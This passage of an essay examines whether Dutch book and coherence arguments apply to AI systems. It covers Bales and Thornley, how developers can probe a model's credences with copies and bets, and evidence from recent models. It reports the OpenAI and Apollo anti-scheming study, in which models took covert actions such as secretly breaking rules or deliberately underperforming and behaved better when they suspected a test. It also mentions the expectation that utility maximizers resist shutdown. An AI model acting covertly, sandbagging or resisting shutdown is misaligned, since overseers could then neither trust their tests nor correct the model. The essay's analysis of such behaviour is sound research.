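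For every model and illness tested, the decisions contained information missing from the stated probabilities. Adding the decisions to those probabilities reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5% or 6% for the other two models, though some of the smaller estimates could be due to chance. So the stronger models' stated probabilities were a fairly good but incomplete guide to their choices. Models that did well on this test were not always coherent, and a Dutch book against the stated probabilities might miss whatever else guided the decisions.

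Even if nothing like a belief lies behind the model's stated probabilities, a user who let a bettor choose whether to buy or sell tickets at the three prices in the stock example could suffer a sure loss of 0.0111 for every unit staked. That would be a good reason not to rely on the model's answers, but it wouldn't show that the model was irrational. Yamin and colleagues' test can't settle whether the model is irrational either, since a capable model could deliberately misreport its probabilities and choose its actions to match.

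## Does the argument apply to AI systems whose choices inform their developers?

Language models are still incoherent in ways that a bettor can find by asking the right questions. Several writers on AI safety expect much more capable systems to be coherent. They argue that incoherence wastes an agent's resources, so either the developer or the system itself will get rid of it.

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems that can improve themselves will converge on a design from John von Neumann's work in economics, in which the system chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that any other system has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing. He also expected advanced systems to protect themselves and acquire resources, and warned that even a chess-playing robot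 would be dangerous without very careful design.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives some simple examples of the losses. In one, you have credence 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.7 that it will land tails. Someone offers you 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. By your credences, the offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so you accept and lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands. Like Pettigrew's pair of prizes, this example involves only one choice.

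In another of Yudkowsky's examples, you prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Many people have both preferences. Yudkowsky will toss a coin. If it lands heads, you get nothing, and if it lands tails, you get the prize selected by a switch. The switch is set to the certain $1 million, but can be moved to the 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, you pay a penny to move the switch, because this changes a 50% chance of $1 million into a 45% chance of $5 million. If the coin lands tails, you pay another penny to move it back. You end up one or two pennies worse off than if you had left the switch alone.

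Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an online article also by Yudkowsky, makes a more cautious prediction about AI. In its example, a system pays $50 for each of three taxi rides, from Berkeley to San Francisco, on to San Jose and back to Berkeley. The system might detect that it has wasted $150, or its programmers might notice and fix the problem. Full coherence takes too much computing power, so some faults will remain. But if humans can predict a large, wasteful fault, an advanced system should be able to find it too. Yudkowsky concludes that such a system will look coherent to us, but adds that no safe method of development should depend on this.

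### Bales on the three premises

According to *AI prediction case study 5*, von Neumann's theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to maximize expected utility. An agent might be exploitable and stay that way. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines this gap in detail. He divides the argument into three premises and rejects them all:

1. If an agent violates any axiom of expected utility theory, there is a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
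2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Knowing that a system acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The axioms in the first premise concern preferences. *Completeness* requires an agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. *Transitivity* rules out preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. *Independence* rules out the pair of preferences in the switch example. *Continuity* requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough.

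Bales points out that nobody has found a sure loss for agents that violate continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and will still pay a penny when the risk is 0.01% or less. The agent may be foolish, but it gets a lower risk for its penny. By contrast, there is a Dutch book against every violation of the probability axioms.

Bales's objection to the second premise applies to credences as well. An agent gains nothing by removing a weakness that nobody will exploit. To exploit an AI system's preferences, someone would have to know what they are, want to take advantage of them and be able to offer the right trades. If the system had circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral could profit. An exploiter could also lie to the system or threaten it, and coherence would not protect it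 from either. Bales adds that ordinary events could present the choices in an order that leaves the system worse off. But then the system has reason to fix only the faults that are likely to come up, much as with the machine that sets its prices at random.

Fixing the faults also takes effort that might save the system more money if it went into improving its stock market predictions. A more coherent successor may also be worse by the system's own preferences. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is training a successor that will keep the first two preferences but prefer A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor would be paying to make things worse.

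Bales also gives examples of successful institutions that are exploitable. Suppose a company has three directors. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. When the board votes by majority, its preferences are circular, even if each director's preferences are transitive. Many companies in very competitive markets use majority votes, so either this weakness rarely costs them much or voting has benefits that make up for it.

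The third premise fails because we can describe any behaviour as maximizing expected utility. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Perhaps it wants a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any history of choices. To predict what a system will do, we need to know something about its values and, Bales adds, its probabilities. We had the same difficulty with the agent for whom money was worth twice as much if A was true, since we couldn't infer its credence from its prices alone.

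Bales accepts a weaker claim: he thinks development will probably push AI systems towards coherence, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues that there is a pressure on AI systems, but grants that the situations in which incoherence does harm may never arise. This weaker version of the argument seems to be the right one, but the strength of the pressure depends on who deals with the system and what they want from it.

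### Coherent credences without complete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley (EJT) denies that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid being exploitable, and says that none of the theorems cited for this claim implies it. The Dutch book theorem is about sure losses, but it restricts only credences, so an agent with coherent credences could still have preferences that don't fit any utility function. The complete class theorem is about strategies, but it assumes that the agent can already rank the payoffs, as we assumed earlier when we wrote them as numbers.

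Thornley is mainly interested in agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer one to the other. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. But if you still have no preference after the dollar is added, there is a *preferential gap* between the two.

You can lose money because of this gap. If you start with the egg and a dollar, you might swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. You had no preference against either swap, but you have lost a dollar. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything you like less than something you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg and a dollar for the album, you refuse the egg alone and keep the album. You didn't prefer the egg to the album, so this doesn't go against your preferences.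 Thornley argues that the policy never requires you to act against a preference, as long as your strict preferences are transitive and you can foresee the offers and your own later choices.

A preferential gap also affects what we can learn from bets. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in A, and we offer it a ticket that wins it the album if A is true. It would buy the album for $100 and sell it for $200, but has no preference at prices in between. If it values the ticket by its expected payoff, it will buy the ticket for up to $60 and sell it for $120 or more. So it has no single fair price for the ticket, even though its credence is exact. An observer might mistake it for the committee, which had two prices because its members disagreed about A.

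In the post's comments, several people defended the exploitation argument. One objected that hardly anyone had claimed that advanced AI must maximize expected utility in every situation, since a very powerful system could violate the axioms in one tiny way that never matters. Thornley replied that an agent that follows his policy isn't exploitable in any situation, however unusual.

Another commenter argued that such an agent will eventually look as if its preferences were complete, because its past choices restrict its later ones. Thornley called this a great point and said he was still working out his view. When someone else argued that only outward behaviour matters, Thornley described a system that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The system has a reason to stop if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it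 wants if it cares about the sequence of trades. So we can't predict whether it will change without some idea of what it cares about.

Another objection was that the policy requires memory, which uses resources, and may not help against an enemy who controls the options. For example, a sheep can't turn down being eaten by a wolf. An AI system's developer has similar control because the developer decides what the system remembers and which choices it gets.

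### What a developer can do that a bettor can't

A developer can ask a system the same question a thousand times, choose the next task after seeing the answers, or start again with an identical copy. The developer is therefore an adaptive bettor, with some powers that no bettor has over a human.

Thornley's policy requires an agent to remember what it has turned down, and a fresh copy of an AI system has no such memory. Suppose one copy swaps the egg and a dollar for the album. The developer then gives the album to a fresh copy and offers to swap it for the egg alone. The second copy has never turned down the egg and a dollar, so the policy doesn't stop it from accepting. Similarly, a fresh copy can't protect itself by refusing the second ticket of a Dutch book, because it doesn't remember that an earlier copy bought the first.

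A Dutch book against several copies of an AI system doesn't always show that any one copy is incoherent. Suppose the first copy has credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A, while the second has 0.5 in each. A developer can sell the first copy a ticket on A for 0.60 and the second a ticket on not-A for 0.50. Together the copies pay 1.10 for tickets that return 1 whether or not A is true. Yet each copy's credences are coherent, and the copies disagree only as two reasonable people might if they had noticed different things.

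To find out whether the problem is disagreement or incoherence, the developer should ask many copies both questions. If nearly all of them give 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A, disagreement can't explain the loss. The stock forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected looked more like this case, because repeating a question usually produced the same answer.

Asking a question can also change the answer. Arbital gives the example of a theorem A and a lemma B that is very helpful for proving it. A system might, for illustration, have credence 0.3 in A when asked about A alone, but credence 0.5 in "A and B" because the mention of B suggests a proof. A developer could buy a ticket on A from one copy for 0.30 and sell another copy a ticket on "A and B" for 0.50. The developer would make at least 0.20, because A is true whenever "A and B" is. But the second copy has learned something from the question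 that the first didn't know. If the developer gave both copies the same hint and still got these answers, it would have found a real fault.

A developer can also avoid paying for test offers by trying every sequence of offers on fresh copies of the system, then giving another copy a fixed list of offers. For the system with credences of 0.6 and 0.5, this rehearsal is just a convenient way to find the Dutch book. But if the system expects its answers to affect later offers, its answers in rehearsal may reflect its strategy instead of its credences.

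The number of copies can matter too. Suppose nine out of ten situations a system faces are real and one is a test, but the developer runs each test on 100 copies. Every 100 situations then produce 90 real runs and 1,000 test runs. A copy that knew only this would have good reason to assign a probability of about 0.92 to being in a test, even though most situations are real. Sleeping Beauty has a similar problem when the coin determines how often she wakes.

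### Facts that only the developer knows

The developer usually knows whether a scenario is a test, but the system may not. Suppose the scenario is a test and the system has credence 0.3 that it is. The developer can buy a ticket from the system for 0.30 that pays 1 if the scenario is a test, and collect the 1. The evidence rule excludes this bet, just as it excluded bets with the friend who had seen the coin, but it still allows the bets on A and not-A.

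A developer may also be able to inspect the system's internal states. A developer who could read the system's credences from them would be in the position of Mahtani's bettor with a spreadsheet, and could make money from a system that was merely unsure of its own credences. The developer should therefore use these readings only to choose bets on which the system loses whatever the facts are, not to bet on facts about the system's mind.

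Bales leaves open whether access to a system's source code would make exploitation more likely. Such access would certainly help the seller with two boxes, but she profited from how the buyer made decisions, not from incoherent credences. So even a developer that can predict a system perfectly needs to ask whether the developer's profit comes from the system's beliefs, values or method of choosing.

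### Who would exploit such a system?

The developer meets two of Bales's conditions for exploiting a system, since it can find out what the system believes and offer it almost any choice. But it usually wants information or better behavior from the system, rather than the system's money.

When a system's choices inform its developer, the fourth premise of the Dutch book argument changes. In that premise, a bettor turns incoherent credences into a sure loss. A developer that finds credences of 0.6 and 0.5 may retrain the system instead of selling it tickets, because the same credences could lead to bad forecasts for users. The system can therefore face pressure to become coherent even if nobody ever exploits it. The programmers in Arbital's example apply this kind of pressure because they don't want their AI to waste money on taxis.

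However, a developer has no reason to remove every fault, since small ones barely affect accuracy and the same effort could make the system better informed. The developer might even want to keep some preferential gaps. Thornley notes that people expect systems that maximize expected utility to resist shutdown, so a developer might prefer a system that has no preference about being shut down.

Outsiders are more likely than developers to want money. If a company lets an AI system trade or negotiate, a customer could open many sessions to look for inconsistent prices and exploit them. The company would bear the loss, so it has a practical reason to check that the system's prices are consistent.

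### Better answers or better beliefs?

Training a system to give coherent answers changes the answers directly, but the developer can't be sure that the system's beliefs change with them. Suppose a system used to state probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A, and after training it states 0.55 and 0.45, so it no longer incurs a penalty for incoherence. To test which probabilities guide its choices, we can offer it a ticket on A for 0.58 and a ticket on not-A for 0.48, where each ticket pays 1 if it wins. The system should buy both if it still acts on the old probabilities, and neither if it acts on the new ones.

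| What training changed | Stated probabilities | Ticket on A at 0.58 | Ticket on not-A at 0.48 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and choices | 0.55 and 0.45 | refuses | refuses | 0 |
| Answers only | 0.55 and 0.45 | buys | buys | −0.06 |

A bettor who read only the stated probabilities would find nothing wrong in either row. In the second row, the system still acts on 0.6 and 0.5, so it pays 1.06 for two tickets that together return 1. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training rewarded certain answers and may have changed what the system says without changing whatever guides its choices.

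The developer could also train the system on these bets, but the system might learn to refuse bad pairs of tickets and still use the old credences when it plans a journey or diagnoses a patient. By Zollman and Dorst's standard, 0.55 and 0.45 are the system's real credences only if it uses them every time it acts.

The developer also has to reward accuracy, or the system's answers may become consistent but inaccurate, as happened with some of Dragonevskiy's models.

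### Evidence from recent models

The evidence is mixed on whether present models have stable beliefs and preferences that such training could change. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that the choices fitted a single utility function fairly well, with a better fit for larger models. But in *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' apparent cultural preferences varied a great deal with the format of the questions. A model's choices can therefore be consistent in one format without showing a preference that holds in another. Andrews and Sarkar's results with irrelevant remarks about coffee raise the same doubt about beliefs.

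A model's stated probabilities are also an unreliable guide to its bets. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski, Liang and colleagues gave models a betting market and found that they often didn't bet in the direction their own probabilities favoured. For example, a model might bet against an event that it had rated more likely than the market price implied. Even some accurate or well-calibrated models did this. In Yamin and colleagues' medical cases, too, stated probabilities were an incomplete guide to decisions. So a Dutch book against a model's answers may not be a Dutch book against its choices, and vice versa.

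Tests can affect behaviour as well. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They looked for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. After OpenAI's o3 model was trained to reason about rules against such behaviour, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

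The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. A developer may therefore not be able to tell from a model's choice in a test what it would do elsewhere. The models need not have planned to mislead anyone, since training might have linked signs of a test with careful behaviour.

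### When is a choice good evidence of a belief?

A developer can infer a system's credence from a bet with some confidence if the following conditions hold:

- *The payoff matters to the system.* AI Impacts points out that coherence arguments apply only to things with preferences that their choices might frustrate. A model that places imaginary bets may not care about winning. We also need to know whether it values the payoff equally in every case.
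- *The offer carries no information.* The system shouldn't be able to learn anything about A from the fact that the developer chose this bet, or from the wording.
- *The choice has no further effects.* If the system expects the answer to change its later tasks or its training, it may choose for the sake of those effects. A promise not to use the answer helps only if the system has reason to believe it.
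- *The choice is stable.* The system should choose the same way in other wordings and whether or not it thinks it is in a test.
- *The same credence guides other decisions.* A number that appears only in bets may be a fact about how the system bets.

These conditions are a matter of degree, and we can calculate how much a failure weakens the evidence. Suppose we offer a system a ticket on A at 0.50 and want to know whether its credence is above or below that price. With probability s, the system is of a kind that buys the ticket whatever it believes, perhaps because training rewarded confidence in A. Otherwise it acts on its credence 95% of the time. If it buys, the evidence favours a credence above 0.50 by a factor of

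(0.95(1 − s) + s) / (0.05(1 − s) + s).

If we ask many identical copies and nearly all of them buy, we can rule out occasional errors as the explanation. But the copies may all be of the kind that always buys, so the factor never gets above about 1/s.

| Chance that the system always buys | One copy buys | Nearly all of many copies buy | One copy refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 for a high credence | no limit | 19 for a low credence |
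| 0.10 | 6.6 for a high credence | 10 for a high credence | 19 for a low credence |
| 0.50 | 1.9 for a high credence | 2 for a high credence | 19 for a low credence |

With a chance of 0.50, even a thousand copies that all buy the ticket provide only weak evidence, because they all share whatever tendency the first one has. The developer would learn more by varying the question or the incentives than by adding copies.

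A refusal is strong evidence in every row, because a system that always buys would never refuse. Similarly, if a model tends to behave well whenever it suspects a test, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere, but a covert action in the same test is much stronger evidence.
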